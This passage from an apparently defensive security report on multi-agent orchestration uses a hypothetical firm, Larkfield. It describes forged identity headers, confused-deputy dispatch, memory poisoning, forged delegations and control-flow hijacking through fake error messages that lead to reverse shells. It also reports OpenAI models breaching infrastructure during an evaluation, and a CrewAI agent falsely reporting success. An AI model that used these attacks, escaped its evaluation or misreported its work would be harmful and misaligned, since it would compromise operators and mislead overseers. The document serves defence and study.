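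The address is a poor test when the proxy runs on the gateway's own machine, because the operator has to put 127.0.0.1 on the list and every program on the machine can connect from that address. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that a local program could bypass the proxy and send the gateway a request with an administrator's name in the header, and the gateway would accept it.

The same could happen at Larkfield. Suppose its engineers use a web dashboard behind a proxy on the orchestrator's machine, and someone installs a copy of the metrics collector there to measure memory use. An attacker who takes over that copy can claim to be any engineer. The firewall rule that blocks the original collector from reaching the orchestrator doesn't apply to the copy, because it connects from inside the same machine.

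OpenClaw's patch, version 2026.5.18, made the gateway refuse identity headers from loopback addresses unless the operator turns on `allowLoopback`. According to OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth*, the gateway also refuses them from its machine's other network addresses. These defaults protect operators whose proxy runs on a separate machine. Operators with a proxy on the same machine have to turn the setting on, and their gateways still can't tell the proxy from other local processes by address. Another copy of the OpenClaw documentation warns that turning it on trusts those processes as much as the proxy.

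SecureLayer7 advises these operators to use OpenClaw's `requiredHeaders` setting to demand a header that a local program can't easily forge, such as a signed statement from the proxy. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, this setting checks only that the header is present and not blank. The gateway doesn't verify the signature, so a program that knows the header's name could put any text in it.

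An identity header can mislead the gateway even when the proxy names the right user, because that user may not have initiated the request. Before version 2026.3.11, the gateway skipped the Origin check for WebSocket connections that arrived with proxy headers. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) describes a malicious page that connected through the proxy from a victim's browser. The connection inherited the victim's identity, and the page obtained administrator access and read the gateway's configuration. The patch made the gateway check the origin of every browser connection, with or without proxy headers.

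### Better evidence about local callers

The simplest improvement is to require a credential from every caller, including local ones. This needn't inconvenience the user. When OpenClaw began requiring authentication for its local browser-control service in version 2026.2.12, it generated a token automatically if the operator hadn't set one. A malicious page or local program can't authenticate without access to the token.

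If the service allows passwords, it has to limit guesses from local callers too. It also has to keep the token away from other programs, which is difficult when they all run under the same operating system account. OpenClaw's documentation warns that running a second gateway under the same account doesn't isolate its credentials from other agents running as that user. An agent that can read its user's files may also be able to read the token.

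Checking the Host and Origin headers protects specifically against requests sent through browsers, and a service needs both checks. In DNS rebinding, the Host header contains the attacker's hostname. If a page contacts 127.0.0.1 directly, the Host header looks normal and only the Origin header shows where the page came from. A missing Origin header doesn't prove that the caller is a local tool, because browsers leave it out of some requests.

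Many developers still omit these checks. An advisory from July 2026 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reports that a Ruby toolkit for the Model Context Protocol checked neither header, which left local servers built with it open to DNS rebinding. When done correctly, the checks can keep out a malicious web page, but they can't establish which program is calling, because a program other than a browser can set both headers to any value.

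The operating system can provide stronger evidence. On Linux and similar systems, programs can communicate through a Unix socket, which has a file path instead of a network address. File permissions control which accounts can connect, and a service can ask the operating system for the caller's peer credentials, which include its user account and, on Linux, its process number. The caller can't change these by editing a header, and a web page can't open a Unix socket. SecureLayer7 suggests a Unix socket as one way to keep other local programs away from OpenClaw's gateway.

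Peer credentials work best on a server where each program has its own account. If the metrics collector ran under a separate account at Larkfield, the orchestrator could reject it while accepting the proxy. On a laptop, most of a person's programs share one account, so the credentials reveal little about which program is calling. If a proxy is calling, the credentials identify the proxy but not the user whose request it is forwarding.

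A signed assertion can identify that user. The proxy writes a statement that names the user, the intended service and the expiry time, then signs it with a private key. Pomerium, one of the proxies that OpenClaw supports, sends such an assertion alongside its plain identity header. The orchestrator has to verify the signature with the proxy's public key and check that the assertion is meant for it and hasn't expired. A compromised metrics collector could still write an engineer's name in a header, but it couldn't produce a valid signature without the proxy's private key.

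Other local programs must not have access to the key, and anyone who copies an assertion may be able to reuse it until it expires. A signature also would not have stopped the malicious page that connected through OpenClaw's proxy, because the proxy would have signed a true statement about the victim. So Larkfield's orchestrator would need to check the origin of requests from the dashboard even if it verified every signature.

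## How can a compromised workload give agents instructions with more authority than it holds?

Suppose Larkfield's orchestrator still accepts every request from an internal address. An attacker who takes over the metrics collector can then get agents to do things the collector has no permission to do. The attacker doesn't need to steal a token or find a bug in the orchestrator's code.

### A threat model for the internal network

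A threat model describes what an attacker controls, can reach and wants, and which parts of the system the defenders assume are safe. Here the attacker controls one workload, the metrics collector. They may have got in through an outdated software library, and they can run their own code on the collector and send requests from its address. The collector's own permissions are of little use to them.

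The attacker can reach the orchestrator. They can also try the document store and the customers' servers, but both refuse anyone without a credential. The measurements help the attacker plan, because they show which services Larkfield runs and when each is busy.

The attacker wants access to every customer's contracts through the document agent, and to the software on customers' servers through the deployment agent. They may also want to run up usage on Larkfield's account with its model provider, or to keep some influence after the engineers discover the break-in and rebuild the collector.

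Larkfield's engineers assume that everything else is safe: the firewall blocks traffic from the internet, the orchestrator's code works as intended, and nobody has copied a credential or tampered with the model. Under these assumptions, the attacker can gain authority only by asking the orchestrator for it. Real attackers often break such assumptions, but making them here isolates this problem.

### What a dispatch request can contain

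Larkfield's dispatch requests contain little more than a task and an agent's name. Commercial platforms accept much more. AWS's *Configure an inline agent at runtime* describes a single call that starts an agent and also sets its model, instructions, available actions, guardrails and sources of knowledge. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the model, system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) and tools belong to an agent's definition, which is separate from the environment the agent runs in.

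These platforms check which customer is calling. Anthropic's *Create Session*, for example, requires any memory store named in a request to belong to the caller's own organization and workspace. That check wouldn't help Larkfield if its orchestrator used such a platform and copied fields from internal callers' requests into its own requests to the platform. The platform would receive a valid request from Larkfield, no matter which internal program had chosen the contents. What the metrics collector could do would depend on which fields the orchestrator copied.

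**Task text.** With this field alone, the collector could ask the document agent to list every customer's contract terms and send back the answer. The agent's standing instructions and tools still set some limits, but careless code can remove them. GitLab (2026) reports in its database of software flaws that the open-source project agentic-flow inserted values such as the task and the agent's name directly into shell commands. A caller who could influence those values could add commands that ran with the privileges of whoever had started the server, without having to persuade a model to run them.

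**System instructions** describe the agent's job and what it must not do, and they generally take priority over the user's messages. AWS requires the caller of an inline agent to supply them, and lets the caller override the default prompts that govern how the agent plans its work. Guardrails, which block chosen topics, are set in the same request, so a hostile caller could leave them out.

A caller may be able to add to the system prompt even on a platform that defines it in advance. When a program attaches a memory store to an Anthropic session, it can include up to 4,096 characters of guidance on how to use the store, and Anthropic places that guidance in the system prompt. If Larkfield's orchestrator copied this guidance from the collector's request, the collector's text would have the same authority as the company's own instructions.

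At Larkfield, the field that names the agent determines which credential the task runs with, and so whether the attacker can read customers' files or replace the software on their servers. It is also one of the easiest fields to check, because it has only two valid values.

A caller who chooses an agent's tools chooses what the agent can do, and on some systems a tool is a program to start. In MCP Connect, which links callers to tool servers, a request could name the program and its arguments. GitLab's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026) explains that the default setup required no authentication, so anyone who could reach the service could run any program on its host. A caller may also be able to choose an agent's credentials. For example, a request to start an Anthropic session can list the IDs of vaults that hold credentials, so a caller who knows only a vault's ID can have the agent use a password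 stored there.

Some agents keep notes between tasks in a memory store. Anthropic gives an agent read and write access to an attached store unless the request restricts it. An attacker who can write to a shared store can influence tasks that other callers start later.

**Execution settings** determine where the agent's code runs, which files it can access and which addresses it can contact. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* lists external data sources and network allowlists among the settings for an agent's environment. If the metrics collector could add the attacker's server to an allowlist, the document agent could send contracts directly to that server.

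Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a common design in which an agent and the code it executes run next to the credentials. An attacker who can get that agent to run a command may be able to copy a credential and use it elsewhere. In Anthropic's newer design, the code runs in a sandbox separate from the credentials. This makes theft harder, but an agent that follows the attacker's instructions can still use the credentials it has.

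A hostile caller may be able to redirect a task that another caller started. OpenAI's *Agents API* lets an application steer an agent while it works and resume an earlier session. If an orchestrator offered the same functions without checking who started each session, the collector could wait for the build system to begin a genuine release and then change the agent's instructions partway through.

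### How the orchestrator raises the caller's authority

The attack works even if the orchestrator accepts only a task and an agent's name. Suppose that at 3 a.m. the collector sends a request for the deployment agent, claiming that the current version is causing payroll errors and asking for last year's version on every customer's server. The old version is genuine Larkfield software, but it has a security flaw that the engineers have since fixed and the attacker knows how to exploit.

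The orchestrator accepts the request because it comes from an internal address, puts the text in a user message and attaches the deployment credential. The text looks like a routine request to undo a faulty release, so the model calls the tool that installs software.

| Component | What it examines | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The sender's address | An internal address |
| Deployment agent's program | Where the task came from | The orchestrator |
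| Language model | The text and its message role | A plausible request from a user |
| Customers' servers | The credential | The deployment agent's valid credential |

Every finding in the table is true. The collector's text gained its authority when the collector sent it to the orchestrator, which put it in a user message, so the deployment agent receives it as an order. If the agent had read the same words in the title of one of the collector's charts, they would have arrived as a tool result, and the model should have treated them as information. The orchestrator then supplies the credential to carry out the order, which makes the orchestrator a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

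Larkfield could add a line to the agent's standing instructions saying that only the build system may request a release. This wouldn't help much, because the attacker could begin the request with "This is the build system" and the model couldn't verify the claim. The model might still object to replacing the software on every server in the middle of the night, but it would be judging whether the request was sensible, not whether the sender had the right to make it.

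Of the components in the table, only the orchestrator deals with the collector directly. If it doesn't establish who is calling, the others can't work that out later from what it gives them. This also makes an investigation harder. Oasis Security points out that by the time an agent's action reaches its target, the logs show only the final credential, not the user who started the task, the agent responsible or the task itself. At Larkfield, the customers' servers would record an ordinary installation by the deployment agent.

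### Ruflo's unauthenticated bridge

In Ruflo, an open-source platform that coordinates groups of up to 100 agents, a caller could skip the agents and use their tools directly. Ruflo, formerly named Claude Flow, connects its agents to their tools through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) bridge. According to The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026), the bridge required no authentication and offered 233 tools, including ones for running shell commands, changing databases, managing agents and storing memories.

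NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026) traces the flaw to Ruflo's default deployment in versions before 3.16.3. The default settings made both the bridge and the database of users' conversations listen on every network interface. If Larkfield had used Ruflo with these settings behind its firewall, the metrics collector could still have sent commands to the bridge without a credential.

A single request could run a command inside the container of Ruflo's bridge, an isolated environment for one program. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* explains that every agent action, tool call and memory operation went through the bridge, so access to it gave access to all of them. An attacker could read the keys that Ruflo used to pay for language models, then start their own agents at the victim's expense. The attacker called the tools directly, so no model had a chance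 to refuse.

Noma Security, which found the flaw, sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from the publicity, but its evidence is strong. Its *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability in Widely Adopted Open Source AI Agent* (2026) reports a working attack on a live default deployment, and Ruflo's maintainer confirmed the same chain of steps in the release notes. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

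There is less evidence of actual harm. MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which recorded no known exploitation and judged that attackers could automate the attack. The assessment is from July 9, before Noma Security's announcement on July 29, so it can't show whether attackers used the flaw once it was widely known.

Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours of the report. The bridge now listens only on the loopback address by default, and operators who open it to the network must turn on authentication. According to Mote, in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface*, the patch also disabled the shell tool by default, protected the database with a login and added tests to stop the old defaults from returning.

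### Poisoned memory after a patch

The patch doesn't remove what an attacker has already written to Ruflo's memory. AgentDB, the platform's learning store, keeps patterns that influence agents' later work, and an attacker with access to the bridge could add false ones. Mote quotes the project's guidance: "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning." The project tells operators to search the store, remove poisoned entries, and replace their model providers' keys.

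Memory gives an attacker a second way to raise the authority of their text. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) explains that anything written to an agent's memory becomes a privileged input when the agent reads it back. Suppose Larkfield gave its document agent a memory shared across all tasks. The compromised collector asks the agent to remember that Larkfield has waived all early termination fees. The engineers find the break-in, rebuild the collector and start requiring a token from every caller. A week later the support application, using a valid token, passes on a customer's question about ending a contract, and the agent answers from memory that there is no fee.

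In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the memory of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which has since been fixed. A single poisoned memory entry could spread to other sessions, other users and subagents, the helpers to which an agent gives parts of its task. Habler uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data until an agent treats both as legitimate. Habler proposes managing memory as strictly as passwords, with a record of where each entry came from, an expiry date and explicit permission to write.

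Poisoned memory entries are hard to remove. Mote warns that an agent may have summarized a malicious instruction, copied it or merged it into another entry, so a security team may never prove that it has found every trace. Mote would rather rebuild the system than trust a memory whose integrity is in doubt, but accepts that companies can't do this every time.

OWASP's Agent Memory Guard is a less drastic option. It takes snapshots, so an operator can restore the memory to an earlier state, and it screens each entry as the agent reads or writes it. In the project's own tests, it caught 37 of 40 attack samples and flagged none of the 15 harmless ones. It checks for things such as leaked passwords, unusually large entries and typical signs of prompt injection. A false statement about termination fees has none of these features and might well pass. Restoring a snapshot would remove it, but the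 engineers would need to know roughly when the attacker wrote it, and they would lose every genuine entry made after the snapshot.

### From an agent to the orchestrator's host

An agent can also gain the authority of the orchestrator that runs it. The orchestrator Paperclip gave agents API keys for communicating with its server, and an agent could use its key to change its own configuration. One setting held a command for preparing the agent's workspace, and the server itself ran that command. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026) explains, anyone with an agent's key could therefore change the setting to run a command of their choice on Paperclip's host.

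GitLab lists the flaw with a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and a fix in version 2026.416.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026) describes it as a break in the trust boundary between an agent's configuration and the server's host. Another setting, which held the path to the agent's instructions file, caused a similar problem. According to OSV's *GHSA-3pw3-v88x-xj24* (2026), an attacker with an agent's key could use it to read other files on the host. That flaw scored 6.5 because it let the attacker read files but not change them.

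Both flaws let an agent write a value that the server would later act on with its own, greater privileges. Better authentication wouldn't have prevented either one, because the agent's key was genuine and Paperclip could identify the agent correctly. Oasis Security argues that an agent's configuration is executable code and needs the same review as other code.

The same design at Larkfield would make the read-only document agent far more dangerous. An attacker could upload a contract with a hidden instruction to change the agent's workspace command. If the agent had a tool that could edit its settings, and the model complied, the orchestrator would run the attacker's command on its own machine. That machine holds the tool credentials for both agents, so an attacker who started with permission to upload a contract could gain the ability to replace the software on every customer's server.

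The agent may also be the attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Larkfield's threat model therefore has to cover hostile requests from its own agents, even if no outsider has broken into them.

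## Do agents check who is instructing them?

If the collector asked an engineer at 3 a.m. to roll back every customer's server, the engineer might phone the build team to check whether the request was real. An agent would make a similar check only if its model flagged the request as suspicious and had some way to follow it up, but most of the evidence about the sender never reaches the model.

### What a model can observe about a sender

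In OpenAI's format, each message has a role, content and a few technical fields, such as the name of the tool that should receive it. No field holds the sender's network address, token or certificate, and Larkfield's orchestrator passes on only the caller's text.

The engineers could put some of this information back by having the orchestrator begin each user message with a line such as "Verified sender: build-system". But the metrics collector could type the same line at the top of its own text, and the model couldn't distinguish it from the orchestrator's. Moving the line to the developer message, where callers can't write, would solve that problem. The model would then have the caller's identity, but only because the orchestrator had already checked it.

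A model can't verify a digital signature just by reading it. The sender calculates the signature from the message and a private key. To verify it, a program runs a calculation on the exact message, the signature and the sender's public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A model that only reads the signature can see that it has the right length and format, but a forger can make a random string that matches both.

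An agent that can run code could verify a request's signature correctly. It would need a public key from a location the attacker can't write to, and it would have to run the check every time, even when the request gave a persuasive reason to skip it. A few lines of ordinary code in the orchestrator can run the same check without interpreting the request.

### The laboratories' rules for instructions between agents

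OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat instructions from other agents. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI gives each instruction the authority of the message that contains it. Tool results, assistant messages, quoted text and text that a developer has marked as untrusted have no authority by default. The model should treat instructions there as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

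None of OpenAI's five roles is reserved for other agents, so an application's developers determine how much authority an agent's message has by choosing its role. The model shouldn't follow instructions in a subagent's report that comes back as a tool result, but it should treat the same report as a user's request if the developers paste it into a user message.

OpenAI also forbids an agent to create subagents unless the agent's instructions authorize it. The agent must make sure that its subagents, and any they create, work within the same limits and stop when ordered to. OpenAI suggests recording those limits in structured fields for the permitted tools, maximum cost and latest finishing time, so that the platform can enforce them. A program outside the model could then check whether agents stay within the limits.

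When the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask for confirmation before taking any action with serious consequences. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki that an attacker has altered. The altered page contains instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should point out that an IT department would be unlikely to want this, and ask the user to confirm. Because the assistant detects the attack from the content of the instructions, it would have much less evidence of an attack if the attacker had requested something an IT department might well want.

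Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It defines "principals" as the parties whose instructions Claude should act on, namely Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers that build on Claude) and users. Claude should treat a party as an operator or a user according to its role in the conversation, whether that party is a human or an AI. If one instance of Claude directs others as subagents, it acts as their operator, their user or both. The orchestrating instance should treat what the subagents send back as information, like a search result, and shouldn't treat instructions in it as commands.

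Claude may also deal with agents that aren't its principals, such as one negotiating for the other side of a sale. It should be courteous to them, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions and can treat them with suspicion if they behave badly. Anthropic acknowledges that roles can be ambiguous in multi-agent systems and expects to provide more detailed guidance.

Anthropic says Claude should be wary of giving more than a user's trust to unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator or Anthropic. Claude can be less wary if the text asks it to be more cautious, because it would do that for a user anyway. This exception is sensible in a chat, but it could cause trouble at Larkfield. A request to postpone tonight's release sounds cautious, but an attacker could use it to keep customers running software with a known flaw.

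Under either company's rules, the collector's request has a user's authority once Larkfield's orchestrator puts it in a user message. The rules set how much weight the model should give each part of the conversation, but they depend on the application to put each sender's text in the right part. The models also don't follow the rules perfectly. OpenAI wrote in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which it has since revised, that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. The preface to the online copy of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* contains a similar warning about Claude.

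OpenAI now sells a feature that makes delegation between agents routine. According to OpenAI's guide, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, a root agent can create subagents, which can create their own, with no fixed limit on depth. Every agent in the tree has access to the same tools. If Larkfield gave one tree both the document search and the deployment tool, a subagent that had just read a hostile contract could also ask to release software.

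However, the developer's own code runs any tools the developer has defined, and OpenAI labels each output item with the agent that produced it, for example `/root/reviewer`. The platform sets this label, so a subagent can't change it by claiming to be someone else. Larkfield's code could use the label to refuse any release that a subagent requests directly, although the root agent might still request one because of something a subagent told it.

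### Twelve attacks on four frameworks

Lazer and colleagues tested what happens when agents receive forged instructions. They built equivalent workflows in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, all running on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Their attacker could submit instructions, plant text in documents and memory, and impersonate an untrusted agent, but had no stolen credentials and no control of the host. An attack counted as successful only if it produced an unauthorized effect, such as opening a protected file, and not if the model merely proposed a forbidden command.

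| Experiment | What the attacker tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Telling the agent to read a secret file | One of four wordings worked, in three frameworks |
| E2 | Hiding the same instruction in a document | Same as E1 |
| E3 | Having the agent read a secret, encode it and write it to a report | The agent read the secret in all four |
| E4 | Having the agent list and delete a directory | No damage in any framework |
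| E5 | Sending encoded instructions through a restricted component | Worked in three, partly in LangChain |
| E6 | Redirecting a file link after the safety check | Worked in all four |
| E7 | Naming a file outside the permitted directory | Failed in all four |
| E8 | Having a planning agent request a remote command line | The request reached the privileged agent, but a filter stopped it |
| E9 | Planting false claims in the current conversation | Agents repeated them in 67% to 93% of answers |
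| E10 | Planting false records in long-term memory | Agents repeated them in 45% to 49% of answers |
| E11 | Forging a delegation from another agent | Worked in all four without protection, in none with it |
| E12 | Forging a reviewer's approval | Worked in all four without protection, in none with it |

E11 and E12 tested most directly whether agents check identity. In E11, the attacker planted a delegation in an ordinary project summary. It named a protected file, gave a reason for reading it and claimed administrative authority. One agent extracted these details into a structured handoff and passed it to a second agent that could read files. The second agent opened the protected file and put the secret in its final report. The handoff had turned the attacker's text into a request from another agent, much as the collector's text at Larkfield becomes an order from the orchestrator.

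In the protected version, a separate stage checked whether the agent that originated the request was allowed to delegate it. If not, the stage deleted the action and the file path from the handoff. It also withheld the file-reading tool from the second agent or replaced that agent with one that had no privileges.

In E12, an agent was supposed to create a file when a trusted reviewer approved. The attacker wrote a message containing a made-up approval, a request number, an authorization level and an instruction to bypass verification. In the unprotected version, the agent created the file because of that message. In the protected version, a reviewer component assessed each request and issued a structured record of the approved action and filename, and a coordinator checked the record's fields before anything ran. This protection worked without blocking genuine requests in the controls.

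Separating privileges between components wasn't enough on its own, because a component without dangerous permissions could still pass instructions to one that had them. In E5, a decoder that couldn't access files or run commands received instructions in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. It decoded them, and the system automatically passed the result to a second component that could create files. That component carried out the instructions in three of the frameworks. In LangChain, it also created a file, but a decoding error changed the file's name.

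The model did better in E1 and E2, where it resisted a plain instruction to ignore previous orders, an imitation of a new task and a fake "SYSTEM UPDATE". The wording that worked presented the secret file as something the agent had to inspect to write a complete summary. AutoGen's agent resisted that wording too, and none of the other three revealed the secret in its answer. So even a small model refused crude claims of authority, but was easier to fool when the forbidden step looked like part of the job.

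OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in July 2024, and its current models are far more capable, so these results may overstate how often today's agents would comply. All four frameworks ran the same model in similar workflows, so their matching results in E11 and E12 are much weaker evidence than four independent findings. Lazer and colleagues also report only one outcome per configuration for those two experiments, not a success rate. In E10, the agents answered only 24% to 33% of legitimate questions accurately, so the results are a poor guide to a memory system that works well.

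The researchers built the protections partly by hand, and they caution that the results apply to those configurations, not to each framework's defaults. They did not comprehensively test credential-based authentication or company identity systems. The study therefore leaves out the check Larkfield most needs, which is for the orchestrator to verify a calling program's credential before any agent starts.

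The E11 protection would probably carry over to other models better than the attack would. An agent without a file-reading tool can't read the file, whichever model it uses. The attack depended on the second agent's model accepting the handoff, and a newer model might refuse it.

### Control-flow hijacking

An attacker can also steer a group of agents without claiming any identity. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next and what that agent does. The attack exploits the status reports and error messages that agents use to coordinate.

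In the simplest case, a user asks to see a file's contents, and the orchestrating agent passes the task to a file-reading agent. The file contains a fake error message followed by the attacker's program. According to the message, the user lacks permission to view the file and must run it as a Python program to get a key. The file-reading agent reports the error. The orchestrating agent tries to work around the error, as it would a real one, and tells a third agent to run the file.

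In most of the tests, the attacker's program opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that gives the attacker a command line on it. In the web version of the attack, a page first led the agents to download the malicious file. The researchers tried the attack on AutoGen, with three ways of choosing the next agent, and on CrewAI and MetaGPT. They used four 2024 models from OpenAI and Google. The table gives the success rates for the two OpenAI models.

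| System | Local file, GPT-4o | Local file, GPT-4o-mini | Web page, GPT-4o | Web page, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 97% | 35% | 58% | 88% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 95% | 70% | 65% | 98% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 87% | 68% | 73% | 100% |
| CrewAI | 68% | 48% | 62% | 43% |
| MetaGPT | 8% | 0% | 90% | 88% |

When users asked directly for the malicious program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it. Older forms of prompt injection almost never worked on these systems either. The agents therefore ran code because of a stranger's file that they wouldn't have run at their own user's request. Triedman and colleagues say the agents that pass on such reports act as confused deputies, making an attacker's request look like output from a trusted agent.

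An agent's refusal didn't always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment warning against executing it. Another agent then executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and wrote warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrating agent, which told it to go ahead.

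These rates come from 2024 models and frameworks close to their default settings, so they shouldn't be read as the odds of an attack today. The attack method is harder to dismiss, because the attacker doesn't have to give the orchestrating agent an order and can instead report a false problem whose obvious solution is to run the attacker's program. Anthropic's rule that a subagent's output is information doesn't rule this out, since an error report is information and an orchestrating agent that ignored errors would be useless.

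### Checking whether a message is relevant

One response is to have another model read the messages between agents and block any call to an agent that is unrelated to the user's original objective or unlikely to further it. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) examines defenses of this kind, including LlamaFirewall, and presents attacks that evaded these checks even when advanced models performed them.

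Jha and colleagues attribute the checker's weakness partly to fragile definitions of what counts as serving the objective, and partly to its incomplete view of what the system is doing. For example, if a user wants to see a file, and a fake permission error makes it seem that the file has to be run first, then running it furthers the objective. A checker that sees only the messages may have no reason to think the error is false. It could block every unexpected step, but agents are useful largely because they find ways around unexpected problems. Jha and colleagues argue that this conflict between safety and usefulness is fundamental.

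Their replacement, ControlValve, generates a graph of which agents may call which others, with rules for each call, and blocks any step that departs from them. It is based on control-flow integrity, which stops an attacker from making a conventional program jump to instructions not meant to run at that point. ControlValve also follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each component only the access it needs.

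For a contract question at Larkfield, the graph might let the orchestrator call the document agent and the document agent search the store, with no path to the deployment agent. A hostile contract could then distort the answer but couldn't lead to a software release. The rules for individual calls also matter. AutoGen's Round-Robin setting called its agents in a fixed order, but Triedman and colleagues still hijacked it in most GPT-4o runs because the order included an agent that could execute code.

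Both kinds of defense look for departures from the original task. If the compromised collector sends that task, there may be no departure to find. The task is to roll back the servers, installing the old version furthers it, and the request goes from orchestrator to deployment agent, as it would in a genuine release. These defenses protect a genuine caller's task from hostile material that agents encounter while carrying it out, so Larkfield still has to establish whether the caller is genuine.

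### Would a better model solve the problem?

Better models could plausibly solve much of the problem. Several of the attacks worked because a model made a poor judgment, such as believing that a text file has to be executed before anyone can read it, which a competent engineer would not believe. Developers can also train models to respect the ranking of roles. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) introduced this approach, and Triedman and colleagues list it among the possible defenses against prompt injection. It should make a model less likely to obey an order hidden in a contract or a tool result.

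It would help less with the collector, because a model that followed the ranking perfectly would still treat text in a user message as a user's request.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to hijack. In the local-file attack, GPT-4o was easier to hijack than GPT-4o-mini in every system that Triedman and colleagues tested, though results for the web attack were mixed. They suggest that more advanced orchestrating agents may complete multi-step attacks more reliably, as they do other tasks. Both models date from 2024, and neither this study nor Lazer and colleagues' experiments included a model from 2026. Jha and colleagues did use advanced models, but as checkers, and still got past them.

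The argument against relying on better models doesn't depend on those results. Suppose the build system and the compromised collector send the same words, and the orchestrator wraps them in the same conversation. The model then receives identical input in both cases, so it carries out the request with the same probability, *p*. It wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly obeys the forged one with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. If the agent performs 95% of genuine releases, it also performs 95% of forged ones, and training can't improve one figure without worsening the other.

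This holds only when the two requests are indistinguishable. Many attackers would have to ask for something no genuine caller would want, such as sending every contract to an unknown address, and a good model could refuse that whoever asked. An attacker may also not know how genuine requests are worded. Better models can therefore narrow the range of forged requests that succeed. The remaining ones resemble routine work, which at Larkfield includes replacing the software on every customer's server.

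A model could also look for evidence beyond the text. Before a release, the deployment agent could use a tool to confirm with the build system that it had requested one. This would catch the collector if the agent checked every time and the attacker couldn't influence the reply. But the proof would come from the tool, and Larkfield could get the same protection more reliably by having the orchestrator check the caller before it starts the agent.

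The model's judgment is more useful when the caller's identity is genuine. If an attacker takes over the build system and uses the system's credential to request last year's version for every customer, the orchestrator will identify the caller correctly and find that it may request releases. A model that treats the request as suspicious, because it would reinstall year-old software for every customer at 3 a.m., might then be the only thing that delays it.

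## How can an orchestrator verify which workload is calling?

The orchestrator needs evidence of which program sent each request to apply Larkfield's lists of which workloads may call each agent. Several kinds of credential can provide this evidence, and they differ mainly in what an attacker has to steal and how long the stolen copy works.

### Five kinds of credential

The table takes the nightly scheduler as the caller and lists the options from weakest to strongest.

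| Credential | What it proves | What a thief can do | How Larkfield replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One static token for all callers | The caller has a copy of the token | Act as any caller until the engineers change the token | Update every caller and the orchestrator together |
| A static token for each caller | The caller has a copy of the scheduler's token | Act as the scheduler until the engineers change the token | Update the scheduler and the orchestrator |
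| A short-lived token from an identity provider | The provider recently issued this token to the scheduler | Act as the scheduler until the token expires | The scheduler requests a new one |
| Mutual TLS with an ordinary certificate | The caller holds the scheduler's private key | Act as the scheduler until the certificate expires or the orchestrator rejects it | The engineers or a tool install a new key and certificate |
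| Attested workload identity | The caller holds a key issued to a program that matched the scheduler's description | Act as the scheduler until the certificate expires, often within hours | Software issues a new key and certificate automatically |

If all callers share one token, as in Ray, the orchestrator can't apply Larkfield's lists. Giving each caller a separate token solves that problem and takes little work, but the scheduler still sends its whole secret with every request, and a copy can end up in a log file or a backup. Static API keys usually last a long time and are hard to replace. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of six companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, calls them an "antipattern" for agent identity.

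An identity provider authenticates programs and issues them tokens. If the scheduler gets a token just before 2 a.m. that expires after ten minutes, a copy found in a log the next morning is useless. But the scheduler needs another credential to prove its identity to the provider, and anyone who steals that credential can keep getting new tokens.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional extension, *OAuth Client Credentials*, for programs like the scheduler that run with no user present. It lets a program send the provider a fixed secret. *OAuth Client Credentials* warns that anyone who obtains the secret can silently authenticate as the program until the owner replaces it, and recommends that the program instead sign a short statement with a private key. In the sample code, the statement expires after five minutes, and the key never leaves the program's machine.

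TLS is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. Normally only the server proves its identity, using a certificate, which is a signed document that ties a name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate too. Each side signs data from that connection with its private key, so an attacker who records the exchange can't reuse it. But mutual TLS doesn't determine how the scheduler gets its key. If an engineer copies a key and a five-year certificate onto the machine, a thief who copies the same files could use them until the certificate expires.

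With attested workload identity, engineers do not have to install a secret. A trusted service examines the program while it runs and gives it a key and certificate only if it matches a description the engineers wrote in advance.

### How the nightly scheduler gets its identity

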